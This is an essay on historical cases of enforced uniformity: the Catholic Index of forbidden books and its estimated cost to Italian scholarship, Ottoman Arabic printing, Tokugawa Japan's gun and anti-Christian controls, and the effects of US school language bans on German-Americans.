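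Paul's Index contained about 1,000 condemnations. According to Becker and colleagues, more than half were of writings that contained nothing against religion but whose authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers protested, and in 1564 a papal commission replaced the Index with a revised list and a set of general rules. One part of the new Index named heretics whose works Catholics had to avoid entirely, another named individual books by authors who were still in the Church, and a third covered anonymous works.

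Printers also needed approval before publishing anything. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* distinguishes this advance censorship from the Index, which banned books already in print. The Roman Inquisition, a network of church courts, enforced the bans. Readers who kept forbidden books risked excommunication and the loss of their property. In Venice, officials searched the customs house and the bookshops, fined the owners of banned volumes and burned the books.

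The 1559 ban caused immediate trouble for doctors. Protestants such as Leonhart Fuchs and Conrad Gessner had written the best reference works on medicinal plants and edited many of the best texts of ancient Greek medicine. Catholic physicians complained that they could not do their jobs without these books, and over the following decades the Church worked out two compromises with the physicians.

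Expurgation meant removing the offensive parts of a book and keeping the rest. Owners, booksellers and churchmen did this by hand with ink, blades and glue. The historian McMahon points out that crossing out a passage also draws attention to it. An essay by Marcus on expurgated books describes a copy of Gessner's *History of Animals* whose owner added strokes to the letters of the author's name until nobody could read it. He also erased the names of Luther and Erasmus, and noted on the flyleaf that the inquisitor of Pisa had authorised him to read the book. Another censor, working on a medical bibliography, crossed out the word "useful" in a description of Fuchs's work.

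The other compromise was a personal licence to read banned books. When the professor of medicine Girolamo Mercuriale moved from Bologna to Pisa in 1595, he had to get permission to take his library. In 1670 the physician Francesco Redi, who held a licence from the Inquisition, joked to his Medici patron that he would have behaved worse than Adam if God had forbidden books instead of fruit.

Marcus argues that this system restricted medical knowledge but also spread it to a limited extent, because censors and doctors had to read the banned books closely and discuss their uses. The Times Higher Education review *Forbidden Knowledge, by Hannah Marcus* calls the licensing "leaky" and adds that the Church's need for medical advice raised the standing of physicians. But the Church tolerated some variety only among a Latin-reading elite and imposed much stricter uniformity on everyone else. Protestant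 religious works stayed off limits even to men like Redi, and inquisitors burned Italian-language Bibles, which ordinary people could have read.

### Measuring the loss to Italian scholarship

Licences may have preserved access to existing books but done little for people who wanted to write new ones. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) try to estimate how much scholars would have published without the Index. They gathered the names of professors and academy members in Italy between 1400 and 1749, about 2,900 of whom left published work. They counted each scholar's publications, including later editions, in WorldCat, a combined catalogue of thousands of libraries, and checked whether the Church had banned any.

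The median number of publications per scholar shows how far Italy fell behind:

| Place | 1400–1469 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–1679 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| France | 20 | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Spain and Portugal | 32 | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 15 | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| All Europe | 27 | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |

The Church banned work by 11% of the scholars active in Italy in 1470–1539 and 5% of those active in 1680–1749. At first the censored scholars were far more productive than their colleagues, with a median of nearly 1,200 publications in 1470–1539, against 93 for all scholars. By 1680–1749 their median had dropped to about 170, against 27. Blasutto and de la Croix suspect the most talented people had moved to safer subjects. They mention Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who gave up mathematics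 and became an authority on church law.

To estimate what would have happened without censorship, they built a model with two kinds of book. Compliant books fit Church doctrine and revolutionary ones do not. Each generation reads a sample of the previous generation's books, keeps the best ideas of each kind and adds new ones. Every author then has one project of each kind, and a printer chooses between them according to their quality and the price they will fetch. The Church can remove a fraction β of the revolutionary books before the next generation reads them. If *m* is the revolutionary share of books in one generation, the share in the next is:

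(1 − β)*m*² / [(1 − β)*m*² + (1 − *m*)²]

The share of revolutionary books is squared because it matters in two ways. A high share means that revolutionary ideas were already good, and it gives the next generation more of them to build on, so small advantages grow. Without censorship, revolutionary books eventually take over if their share starts above 50% and die out if it starts below. Censorship raises this threshold to 1/(2 − β).

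Blasutto and de la Croix calibrated the model to the Italian data and got a β of 18%, which puts the dividing line at about 55%. They estimate that the revolutionary share was 52% in 1470–1539, barely enough to grow in a free market and slightly too low to survive the Index. In their simulation, the share falls to 29% by 1680–1749, whereas with β set to zero it rises to 62%.

Output here is the logarithm of each scholar's publications. The simulated average for 1680–1749 is 4.2 with censorship and 6.0, or 43% higher, without the Index.

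The model also separates two causes of the loss. One is missing books, which left later authors with less to learn from and lowered the quality of their work. The other is the shift towards compliant work, which was less productive on average. Taken alone, the first accounts for 68% of the loss and the second for 83%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the two effects overlap. If the overlap is divided in proportion, each cause accounts for about half of the loss.

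### How far to trust the estimate

The 43% figure is a percentage of a logarithm, so it is easy to misread. A gap of 1.8 on this scale means roughly six times as many publications for a typical scholar. That seems too large, because it would give Italians around 400 publications each, when the real British average on the same scale was about 100. The model also overstates what Italians published under censorship, putting the average at 4.2 on the log scale when it was actually 3.4. When Blasutto and de la Croix compare the two countries, they instead raise the true Italian figure by 43%, which puts Italy slightly ahead of Britain.

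The model's result is also sensitive to the starting share of revolutionary books. If that share had been 49% instead of 52%, they would have declined even without the Index. The model has no stable state in which both kinds of book persist, although real libraries have always held both.

Blasutto and de la Croix tested many other assumptions, and their estimates range from 27% to 59%. Allowing for some banned books staying in print makes almost no difference. If the Church lost its power to enforce the bans in 1680 rather than 1750, the effect drops to 31%. The effect is 27% for scholars born in northern Italy and 52% for those born further south, where the Church was stronger. Printers in the basic model respond only to quality and price, not to fear. In a version where authors or printers also hold back to avoid punishment, removing both the bans and the fear raises output by 68%.

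Italy had other problems in these centuries. Trade moved to the Atlantic, plague struck repeatedly and income per head fell by about 20%. Blasutto and de la Croix find that steady incomes would have raised output by only 12% in 1680–1749, and that shorter lives had an even smaller effect. But in their model, income matters only because it limits how many books people can buy. A poorer Italy could also afford fewer professorships and less patronage, which the model leaves out. They also don't test the theory that powerful guilds held the country back.

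Comparing countries gives limited evidence that enforcement, rather than Catholic belief, reduced scholars' output. France was Catholic but never accepted the Roman Index, and its scholars' output fell much less than Italy's. Spain and Portugal had powerful inquisitions of their own, and their scholars' output fell even more steeply than Italy's, though Spain also had severe economic troubles.

The most famous Italian scholars remained about as productive as their European peers, which complicates the story of lost talent. Among scholars with a long Wikipedia article, the appendix reports a median of 668 publications for Italians in 1680–1749, against a European median of 666. However, Italy's share of these scholars had fallen from about half in the fifteenth century to a fifth. Censorship probably did serious damage to Italian scholarship, though the direction of the effect is much more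 certain than its size.

### Printing beyond the censors' reach

The Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 for defending the view that the Earth moves round the Sun. It banned his *Dialogue*, confined him to his house and forbade him to publish. Two years later a Latin translation of the *Dialogue* appeared in Strasbourg. In 1638 a Dutch firm in Leiden used a manuscript sent out of Italy to print his *Two New Sciences*, one of the founding works of modern physics.

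In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr uses cases like this to argue that nobody could suppress an idea everywhere in Europe because it had many rival states. Authors in danger could move or send their work abroad, and rulers often liked the prestige of hosting a famous scholar. Mokyr adds that division alone would not have been enough. Scholars also wrote to one another across borders, read the same books and judged one another's work, in a community they called the Republic of Letters. A Dutch printer could therefore sell an Italian's book to readers across the continent. Mokyr argues that heterodox thinkers had fewer places to go in a unified empire like China.

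Becker and colleagues compared the change in how often printers published an author after his name went on an index of banned books with the trend for unlisted authors. Within 500 km of Paris, the index of 1544 reduced a listed author's chance of being published in a given city and decade by 23%. Most of the other indexes also had some effect, though the results for the number of editions are more mixed. Paris lost business to printers in Lyon and other towns where its theologians had less power. Becker and colleagues also found that cities which kept printing banned authors were more likely to attract famous people. Tolerant cities may have had other attractions, so this does not prove that their presses drew people in.

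Surviving copies of Copernicus's book on the heavens show how unevenly Catholic Europe followed Rome's orders. In 1620 the Congregation of the Index, the committee of cardinals in charge of the list of banned books, told owners to correct about ten passages. The historian Owen Gingerich examined hundreds of copies and found the corrections in more than half of those that had been in Italy, but in hardly any from France or Spain.

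A book printed abroad still had to get past the censors at its destination. Two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market well could not get around the tighter controls of the late 1550s, according to Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands*. Places of refuge were also unreliable. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, dates serious censorship in Venice to 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power changed the republic's relations with the pope. Michael Servetus, who denied the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553, but the Calvinist authorities of Geneva then burned him.

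Italy was divided into many states, yet the Index worked there. Multiple jurisdictions protect an idea only if at least one has a reason to tolerate it. In early modern Europe that reason was often hostility to Rome, so the freedom Mokyr describes depended partly on the same split that caused the wars of religion.

### What else came off the presses

Printers beyond the censors' reach also published inflammatory material. In October 1534 French Protestants put up posters in Paris and other towns denouncing the Catholic mass as a fraud. One reportedly appeared on the door of the king's bedchamber. The posters came from a printer in Neuchâtel, in what is now Switzerland, where the king of France had no authority. King Francis I, who had been fairly lenient until then, had Protestants burned and briefly banned all printing in France.

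Witch-hunting manuals did more lasting harm. The best known was the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer's *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), which appeared in 1486 and went through more than 25 editions by 1669. It taught magistrates how to identify, interrogate and convict witches. In *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (2024), Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao studied 553 cities and found that trials spread after new editions of such manuals came out, and that cities copied their neighbours. But printers may have reissued the books because interest in witches was already growing.

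Competition between churches seems to have made witch trials worse. Leeson and Russ (2018), in *Witch Trials*, collected records of more than 43,000 prosecutions across Europe and found that most took place where Catholics and Protestants were competing hardest for followers. They argue that each church used trials to advertise its power against the Devil. By contrast, the Spanish Inquisition sent an investigator to the Basque country in 1611, and he found no evidence that the accused had practised witchcraft. Its central council imposed strict standards of proof in 1614, after which it almost stopped executing witches. A strong central authority could restrain local panics, which often went unchecked in small German territories that had no effective authority above them.

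This restraint came from rules about evidence rather than from censorship. Rome never put the *Malleus* on the Index, and Venetian printers published new editions in the 1570s. Because the Church's censors were looking for heresy, they could allow an orthodox book even if it led to people being killed.

### Arabic-script printing in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire is a common example of a state that fell behind because its rulers banned the press. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by 1493, but no Muslim there printed in Arabic script until 1729, when Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, published a dictionary. His licence from the sultan excluded religious works.

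Many histories blame the Ottoman delay in adopting printing on decrees by Bayezid II in 1485 and Selim I in 1515. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017) traces this story to European writers and finds no sound evidence for it. Nobody has produced the text of either decree, and in 1588 Murad III protected merchants who imported printed books in Arabic script. Readers may have preferred handwritten books, which the empire's many scribes could supply. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin 2012) offers a political explanation, that sultans relied on religious scholars to legitimise their rule and printing threatened those scholars' control over learning. Official permission was not enough to create a large market, since Müteferrika published only 17 titles. Without better evidence of a ban, we can learn little about the effects of coercion from the Ottoman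 delay.

### Was the Index stable?

The Index lasted from 1559 until 1966, when the Vatican ended its legal force. That is far longer than Louis XIV's ban on Protestantism or the settlement of 1648. It survived the French Revolution and the loss of the pope's territories in 1870. But the Church's power to enforce it faded much earlier. Blasutto and de la Croix end their study in 1750 because the Church may have lost its capacity to censor after that. By the twentieth century the Index depended on Catholics' consciences, since they could buy most of the listed books in ordinary shops.

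Censorship also did much of what the Church wanted. Italy and Spain remained Catholic and had no religious civil wars like those in France, though the Inquisition's trials contributed to this along with its book bans. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) call censorship a "mixed blessing" for the Church, because the Church quelled dissent but lost creative minds.

The Inquisition burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno in 1600 and terrorised many humbler people, but most banned authors suffered little or nothing, often because they were dead or lived abroad. John Barclay, whose satire of Jesuit schools went on the Index in 1608, later moved to Rome at the pope's invitation. Much of the harm lay in works that people never wrote, which made it hard for anyone at the time to notice.

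The Church could correct some mistakes quickly. It revised Paul IV's list within five years, and it made concessions to physicians because they were well organised and could explain why they needed books by Protestants to treat sick Catholics. Astronomers had a weaker case because their work had little bearing on health. The corrections of 1620 let them use Copernicus's calculations if they treated the Earth's motion as a convenient assumption. Evidence that the Earth does move accumulated largely in countries where the Index had no force, and Rome did not formally allow Catholics to publish the Earth's motion as fact until 1822.

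## Guns and Christianity in Tokugawa Japan

In the seventeenth century, Japan's rulers set up controls over weapons, religion and foreign contact that lasted for more than two hundred years. They had no neighbour willing to print banned books or take in followers of a banned faith, whereas European rulers usually did.

Japan's regional lords had been fighting one another for decades by the time muskets arrived. By the traditional account, Portuguese traders brought matchlocks to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and the local lord bought two and had a swordsmith copy them. Half a century later, gunners made up about 30% of Japanese forces, according to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026). Jesuit missionaries arrived in 1549. They converted several lords and perhaps 300,000 people, around 2% of the population.

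The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi finished unifying Japan in 1590. After Hideyoshi's death, Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his rivals and in 1603 took the title of shogun, or military ruler. His descendants governed from Edo, now Tokyo, until 1868. Some 260 lords continued to run their own domains, with their own taxes, laws and soldiers, and the Tokugawa imposed uniformity only on matters they thought dangerous.

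### Swords, guns and gunsmiths

In 1588 Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and firearms, and said he would use the metal for a giant statue of the Buddha. Local authorities collected the weapons. In one county of Kaga province, with about 3,400 households, they took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 700 daggers and 160 spears, according to Samurai Archives' *Sword Hunt*. Galindo García points out that the Kaga record includes no guns.

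Drawing on Japanese historians, Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun* that Hideyoshi's sword hunt was mainly meant to stop villagers from carrying swords, which marked a man as a member of the samurai warrior class. His government made little effort to take villagers' guns, which they needed against boar and deer. Enforcement also varied by region. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto, in the south, ordered villagers to carry short swords and fined those who did not.

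The Tokugawa were much stricter about what people did with weapons. In 1610 they announced that if villagers used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water, the government would kill everyone in the village. Enomoto cites records of well-armed villages that held back from fighting because they feared this punishment.

Licensing came later. In 1657 the shogunate limited guns in the region around Edo to hunting and scaring animals away from crops, and in the 1680s it extended similar controls to the whole country. Farmers' guns nominally belonged to the lord, who lent them out by the season or the year, and the village kept track of who had them. One village refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave it to someone they trusted more.

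The shogunate also controlled supply. In 1607 it made Nagahama, a leading gunsmithing centre, the only authorised place to produce guns and gunpowder. The smiths could not take their skills to other provinces or sell a gun without first reporting to Edo, and a resident magistrate supervised them. He paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they would not need to sell in secret. But the monopoly was incomplete, and smiths in the port of Sakai were still making about 290 guns a year in the 1620s.

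### Keeping the lords in line

Lords were a greater danger than villagers because they had armies. From 1635 the shogunate required them to spend alternate years in Edo and to keep their wives and heirs there permanently, effectively as hostages. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads looked for guns going into Edo and women coming out, since a lord planning a revolt would want to smuggle in weapons and get his family away. The travel and the second household also used up money that lords might have spent on soldiers.

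The shogunate could easily check whether a lord had turned up in Edo, but it was much harder to know what he did at home. Galindo García describes a tacit bargain in which the shogunate overlooked much as long as a lord showed outward obedience and kept disorder out of sight. In 1675 the shogunate had to repeat a 1661 order on gun licences.

### The campaign against Christianity

Japan's rulers came to see Catholicism as a possible prelude to European conquest. Hideyoshi ordered the missionaries to leave in 1587 but did little to enforce the order. In 1597, after the wreck of a Spanish ship set off rumours of an invasion, he executed 26 Catholics at Nagasaki. The Tokugawa banned the religion nationwide in 1614. Officials destroyed 11 churches in Nagasaki and deported missionaries and prominent converts to Macao and Manila, according to *The Nagasaki Magistrates’ Special Mission to Eradicate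 Christianity*, a text from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism.

In late 1637, heavy taxes drove peasants on the Shimabara peninsula and the nearby Amakusa islands, many of them Christians, to rebel against their lords. Enomoto gives estimates of 14,000 rebels and a government army of 120,000 with cannon. The army still struggled, perhaps because the rebels hunted regularly and were good shots. When the rebels' last stronghold fell in 1638, the army killed nearly everyone inside. The dead, including the rebels' families, may have numbered 37,000.

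The shogunate also punished the lords whose misrule had led to the revolt, and executed one of them. The lord who controlled Amakusa had confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels before the shogunate removed him. His successor gave the guns back to the villagers in 1639.

The government was far less forgiving about religion. In 1635 it banned Japanese people from going abroad or returning, on pain of death. In 1639 it expelled the Portuguese, and it soon confined Dutch traders to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Trade with China, Korea, the Ryukyu islands and the Ainu people of the north continued under supervision.

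An office for religious inspection opened in 1640. Officials rewarded informers, made suspects trample on Christian images, and tortured Christian priests until they renounced their faith. They also required households to register with a Buddhist temple, whose priest certified that the members were not Christians. Scheid (2024), in *Domain Shinto as a Testing Ground of Early Modern Shinto*, dates the nationwide order for such inspections to 1665. Before then, officials had inspected mainly communities with a Christian past. A few lords had Shinto shrines issue some of the certificates, but in 1687 the shogunate insisted on Buddhist temples. Mino, in *Anti-Christian Policy in its Working*, describes how local officials in the southern domain of Usuki also monitored the descendants of Christians and kept paperwork on them at different stages of their lives.

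This arrangement gave temples a captive market. *Control, repression, and tolerance in early modern Japanese religion*, from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, describes how they used the anti-Christian policy to tie every household to Buddhist funeral rites. Someone forged a law, dated 1613, that obliged parishioners to have a Buddhist funeral. Historians thought it was genuine until the 1990s, but it probably reflects eighteenth-century rules. By the 1660s hardly any Christians were left to find, and Scheid argues that the government was using "an imaginary Christian threat" as a pretext for supervising everyone else.

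### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this period famous in a short 1979 book, also called *Giving Up the Gun*. He argued that Japan mastered firearms in the sixteenth century and then, after 1637, gave them up for over two hundred years. In his account, the samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman from a distance, and their attachment to the sword helped them abandon the gun. This was an encouraging precedent for readers who hoped to get rid of nuclear weapons. MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) lists the book as course reading, with the question of what we can learn from Japan "to save ourselves from destruction and dehumanization".

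Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, praised Perrin's telling of the story but could not see how the episode proved, as Perrin claimed, that a no-growth economy is compatible with a prosperous and civilised life. Historians of Japan have since also rejected Perrin's central claim that the country abandoned guns, because guns remained common. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 in circulation during the Tokugawa period, most of them old but still working. In part of the Kumamoto domain, the number owned by villagers rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, years when Perrin says the country was abandoning them. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns and the samurai only 200.

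The samurai didn't despise guns either. By the end of the period, schools of marksmanship had produced more than 200 scrolls on the subject. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) examines how guns became part of the political pageantry of the shoguns and lords, who displayed them in processions and used them on ceremonial hunts.

Perrin was right that gun production eventually fell, though it fell much later than he suggested. Sakai's smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653, well after the Shimabara revolt. By about 1700 they were making far fewer, and Galindo García gives two figures for that period, about 500 and fewer than 50. Peace explains much of the decline, since armies were no longer losing guns in battle and villagers could hand theirs down with the licence. The restrictions also contributed, because farmers who wanted new guns often could not buy them legally. An illegal trade grew up to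 supply them.

Part of Perrin's claim holds up. Japan largely stopped firing guns at people and stopped improving them. From 1643 the Japanese knew of flintlocks, which used a spark from a flint instead of the matchlock's burning cord, but they treated them as curiosities and diplomatic gifts.

Enomoto attributes the low level of violence to a combination of factors. A central government could now settle disputes between domains and villages, so people had less need to defend themselves. Lords and villagers also informally understood that neither would shoot at the other. Protesters sometimes brought guns but fired them as signals. On this account, gun control in Tokugawa Japan was closer to a narrow rule against private violence, and villages did much of the enforcement. The religious policy was much more intrusive because it made every family take part in the rites of an approved faith.

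### The balance of two centuries

Tokugawa Japan is the strongest case so far for imposed uniformity, judged by duration. Japan had no major war between 1638 and the 1860s, and the ban on Christianity lasted from 1614 to 1873. Louis XIV's ban on Protestantism lasted less than half as long.

The authorities executed several thousand Christians, mostly before 1650, in addition to those killed at Shimabara. After that, they relied more on paperwork and threats. Engelbert Kaempfer, a German doctor who lived in Japan in the early 1690s, thought Japanese judges were responsible for fewer deaths than judges in Christian countries. But lords' families still lived as hostages, and the authorities could punish a whole village for what a few people had done.

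The persecution probably did little for the peace. Christians were a small minority, and their one large revolt came 23 years after the ban and was also about taxes. The controls on the lords probably mattered far more, just as disarming the Huguenots had mattered more in France than outlawing their worship. A defender of the ban could reply that several lords had been Christians, and that a Christian lord with Spanish or Portuguese support might have restarted the civil wars, though this can't be tested because the shogunate enforced the ban.

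The ban did not completely succeed either. In 1865 a group of villagers approached a French priest at the new Oura Cathedral in Nagasaki, and one woman whispered "our hearts are the same as yours", as Rappler recounts. Their families had practised in secret for about 250 years, without priests, and had mixed Buddhist and Shinto elements into their worship. The ban had greatly reduced the number of Christians, from about 150,000 in 1639 to about 40,000 in the 1860s, according to Japan Powered's *Shimabara Rebellion*. But temples had been certifying the remaining Christians as Buddhists for generations. Like Louis XIV's officials, the inspectors had measured outward conformity. After the 1865 meeting, the authorities deported more than 3,000 villagers from Urakami, near Nagasaki, before pressure at home and from Western governments helped to end the ban.

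The regime coped well with domestic shocks, including severe famines in the 1780s and 1830s, frequent peasant protests and the end of the main Tokugawa line in 1716, but it did not cope with a foreign threat. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Edo Bay with four warships, two of them steam-powered, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had no navy or coastal guns that could stop him, and the shogunate signed a treaty the following year.

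The shogunate could not afford to modernise the country's defences alone, so it had to give up the controls that had kept it in power and let the lords buy modern weapons. In 1868 an alliance led by the Satsuma and Chōshū domains overthrew it.

Shoguns could correct some mistakes at home. Tokugawa Yoshimune eased the ban on imported books that touched on the West in 1720, and he relaxed his predecessors' limits on live ammunition in 1722. The military weakness was much harder to correct. Writers had been warning about foreign ships and weapons since at least the 1820s, but in 1839 the government arrested scholars who criticised its policy towards foreign ships. Japan had also fought no foreign war since the 1590s, so it had no small defeats that might have proved the critics right.

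### Why the controls held

The Tokugawa could control guns and suppress Christianity largely because Japan was protected by the sea and had no hostile neighbours. China and Korea had no wish to invade, while Spain and Portugal were too far away to support Christians or discontented lords in Japan. The Dutch wanted trade, were willing to do without missionaries, and even bombarded the Shimabara rebels from a ship. Japanese Christians were thus another minority without foreign backing, the kind that Mylonas expects states to assimilate.

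Leaving Japan was also nearly impossible. While a Huguenot could walk to Geneva, a Japanese Christian needed an ocean-going ship and risked execution. The lords and villages had their own reasons to help enforce the rules, since they had lived through the civil wars and the shogunate let them run most of their own affairs.

These conditions rarely occur together. A European king who let his army's weapons fall two centuries behind would have lost territory long before he noticed what else his country had missed. Korea is the closest parallel. Its rulers also restricted foreign contact, executed thousands of Catholics in the nineteenth century and were outgunned by foreign warships. But Korea was also protected partly by its distance from Europe, so it is hardly an independent test.

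Steamships ended that distance, and no state has since been so far from its rivals. A singleton would recreate Japan's position on a world scale, because it would have no rivals and people would have nowhere else to go. It might keep the peace for as long. But Japan caught up after 1868 by buying foreign ships and hiring foreign engineers, and a singleton would have no foreigners to learn from.

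## Language bans and assimilation in schools

Tokugawa inspectors could make a family register as Buddhist, but they had little control over what parents taught at home. Compulsory schooling later gave governments several hours a day with nearly every child, and many governments used that time to replace a minority's language with the national one. Schools also provide better causal evidence than most of the earlier cases, because neighbouring places sometimes had different laws in the same year and censuses let researchers follow the pupils into adulthood.

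### The ban on German in Indiana and Ohio

In 1900 German immigrants and their children made up more than a tenth of the US population. They ran a large network of church schools that taught in German. Cities such as Cincinnati and Indianapolis also offered half a day of German in some public schools, partly to draw children away from the church schools. In 1889 Wisconsin passed a law to restrict teaching in foreign languages, but repealed it two years later after fierce opposition from Lutherans and Catholics. Milwaukee's public schools kept their German programme until 1918 (Greenberg 2025, *Standardizing Americanization*).

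Public opinion turned against German speakers when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. Over the next six years, 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools, and in 1919 Indiana and Ohio banned German by name. The Supreme Court struck down Nebraska's law in 1923, ending the restrictions on private schools nationwide, but most church schools never resumed teaching in German.

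In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) studied how the ban affected boys who were at school at the time. She compared Indiana and Ohio with their neighbours Michigan and Kentucky, which had no ban. Within each state, she compared boys young enough to be affected, born from 1903 onwards, with older ones who had already left school. The older group shows how the states differed before the ban, and the neighbouring states show what changed for everyone of that age. Her method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts both to estimate the ban's effect. For example, the share of German-American recruits who had volunteered for the army differed between the two pairs of states by about 2 percentage points among the older recruits, but by 9.6 points among the younger ones.

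Fouka started with nearly 31,000 American-born males who had German parents and lived near these state borders in 1920, and found almost half of them in the census of 1930 or 1940. She looked at whether they married women of German ancestry and what they named their children. Her index of names runs from 0, for names no Germans used, to 100, for names only Germans used. Clyde scores 0 and Hans 96. She used a separate sample of 897 army recruits with German parents to measure volunteering for the Second World War, in which they might have to fight their parents' country.

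| Measure | Estimated effect of the ban | Chance of an effect this large under random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Names of children | More German, comparable to choosing Adelbert over Ted | 4% for all children, 2% for first sons |
| Marriage to a woman of German ancestry | About 7 to 9 percentage points more likely | 18% |
| Volunteering, 1940–1942 | About 7 to 9 percentage points less likely, when 13% of younger men volunteered | 1% |

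For the last column, Fouka assigned the ban to states and age groups at random 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced an effect as large as the real one. She also found no sign that the names chosen by men in Indiana and Ohio were already becoming more German before the ban. The effect on names was largest for men born between 1907 and 1912, who were most exposed to the ban. Leaving out Cincinnati made little difference to the results for names and marriage. Among recruits with Italian parents, who had no comparable network of schools, she found no clear effect on volunteering.

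The marriage result is the weakest of the three. Before Fouka allowed for the number of potential German spouses, her estimate pointed towards more marriage outside the group but was not statistically significant. Warren's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration* summarises the same research and gives an increase of only about one percentage point, so the estimate may have changed between drafts. The effect on volunteering falls to 4.4 points when Fouka allows each state its own trend over time.

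The study covers only four states, which is a broader weakness. Anything else that affected young German-Americans in Indiana and Ohio, but not in Michigan or Kentucky, would look like an effect of the ban. Fouka responds that campaigners in Michigan pushed for a ban just as hard as those in Ohio, and that the outcome depended largely on chance local circumstances. Her later published article, Fouka (2020), reports effects in the same direction on all three measures.

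### How a ban can backfire

Fouka thinks the ban harmed integration through the affected men's parents. The men stayed in school about a quarter of a year longer than they would have without the ban, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that it made lessons harder to follow.

When a school teaches in the minority's language, parents who care about their culture can leave part of the work of passing it on to the teachers. A ban takes that help away, so these parents do more themselves, perhaps by speaking German at dinner or sending the children to a German Sunday school. As other families in the community do the same, the children have friends with a stronger German identity. This makes being German more rewarding, which gives parents a reason to do even more. If the extra effort is large enough, it more than makes up for what the school has stopped doing.

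Fouka sets this out in a model adapted from the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier. In a simplified version, the probability that a child keeps the minority identity is:

P = 1 − q(1 − λ)

Here q is the chance that the child meets a role model from the majority culture at school, and λ is the strength of the identity that the parents have instilled, from 0 to 1. A child gives up the identity only by meeting such a role model and being won over. Parents choose λ by weighing the effort against the risk of losing the child to the other culture. If all the families in a community are alike, they settle on:

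λ = qv / (1 − bq)

where v is how much parents care about passing on their culture and b is the strength of peer influence. A language ban raises q.

Take a community of strongly attached parents, with v = 0.8 and b = 0.5, and suppose that the ban raises q from 0.4 to 0.6. Before the ban, λ is 0.32/0.8 = 0.40, so a child keeps the identity with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.76. After it, λ rises to 0.48/0.7, or about 0.69, and the probability goes up to about 0.81. The same calculation for other communities gives different results:

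| Community | Children who keep the identity before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly attached parents (v = 0.3), with peer influence (b = 0.5) | 66% | 55% |
| Strongly attached parents (v = 0.8), no peer influence (b = 0) | 73% | 69% |
| Strongly attached parents (v = 0.8), with peer influence (b = 0.5) | 76% | 81% |

These values are only illustrative, but they show that parents' resentment isn't enough to cause a backlash. In the second row, parents work harder and fewer children still keep the identity. The policy backfires only when strong attachment and peer influence combine. Averages can also mislead. If there were about two communities of the third kind for every one of the first, the overall share of children keeping the identity would hardly change, even though it had risen in one kind of community and fallen in the other.

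Some of Fouka's other results support this account. The effect on names was larger in counties with many Lutherans, whose churches were especially committed to German schooling. It disappeared or even reversed among men with a German father and a non-German mother, who had probably grown up with a weaker German identity. In *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (2023), Fouka also compares Sunday-school enrolment and the use of German in church services across states with and without a law, and presents the comparison as direct evidence that communities made up for what the schools had dropped.

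However, men with only one German parent were also less likely to volunteer, by as much as 9.5 points, which the model does not predict. The effect on names was stronger where Germans made up less of the population. The model can explain this, since isolated parents can't rely on classmates to pass on the culture. But French Protestants, after Louis XIV outlawed their worship, held out best where they were the majority. A small minority may react most strongly to a ban and still have more trouble surviving it.

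### Laws that changed little

In *Did the Americanization Movement Succeed?*, Lleras-Muney and Shertzer (2015) studied the effects of English-only school laws on all immigrant groups across the United States. They used the censuses of 1910, 1920 and 1930 to compare children within each state before and after it passed a law requiring every school, including private ones, to teach in English. About 15% of pupils lived under such a law in 1910, and 47% did by 1920.

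Lleras-Muney and Shertzer estimated that the laws raised literacy by 1.9 percentage points and the ability to speak English by 2.2 points among foreign-born children aged 10 to 16, but neither estimate was statistically significant. The laws did raise literacy by about 7 points among children in central cities and by about 9 points among those whose parents spoke no English. Using the 1940 census and wartime enlistment records, they found no robust effect on schooling, wages or citizenship among immigrants who had grown up under the laws.

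One reason is that immigrants were learning English anyway. The share of foreign-born children who spoke it rose by about 15 percentage points between 1910 and 1930. Americans were also giving up German without being legally required to. About a fifth of public high-school pupils studied it in 1910 and fewer than 1% did by 1922, with the steepest fall in states that had no English-only law. Some families may also have avoided the laws, since private enrolment rose sharply after 1920 where a law covered only public schools. By contrast, laws that raised the minimum age for leaving school to work increased immigrants' schooling and later wages.

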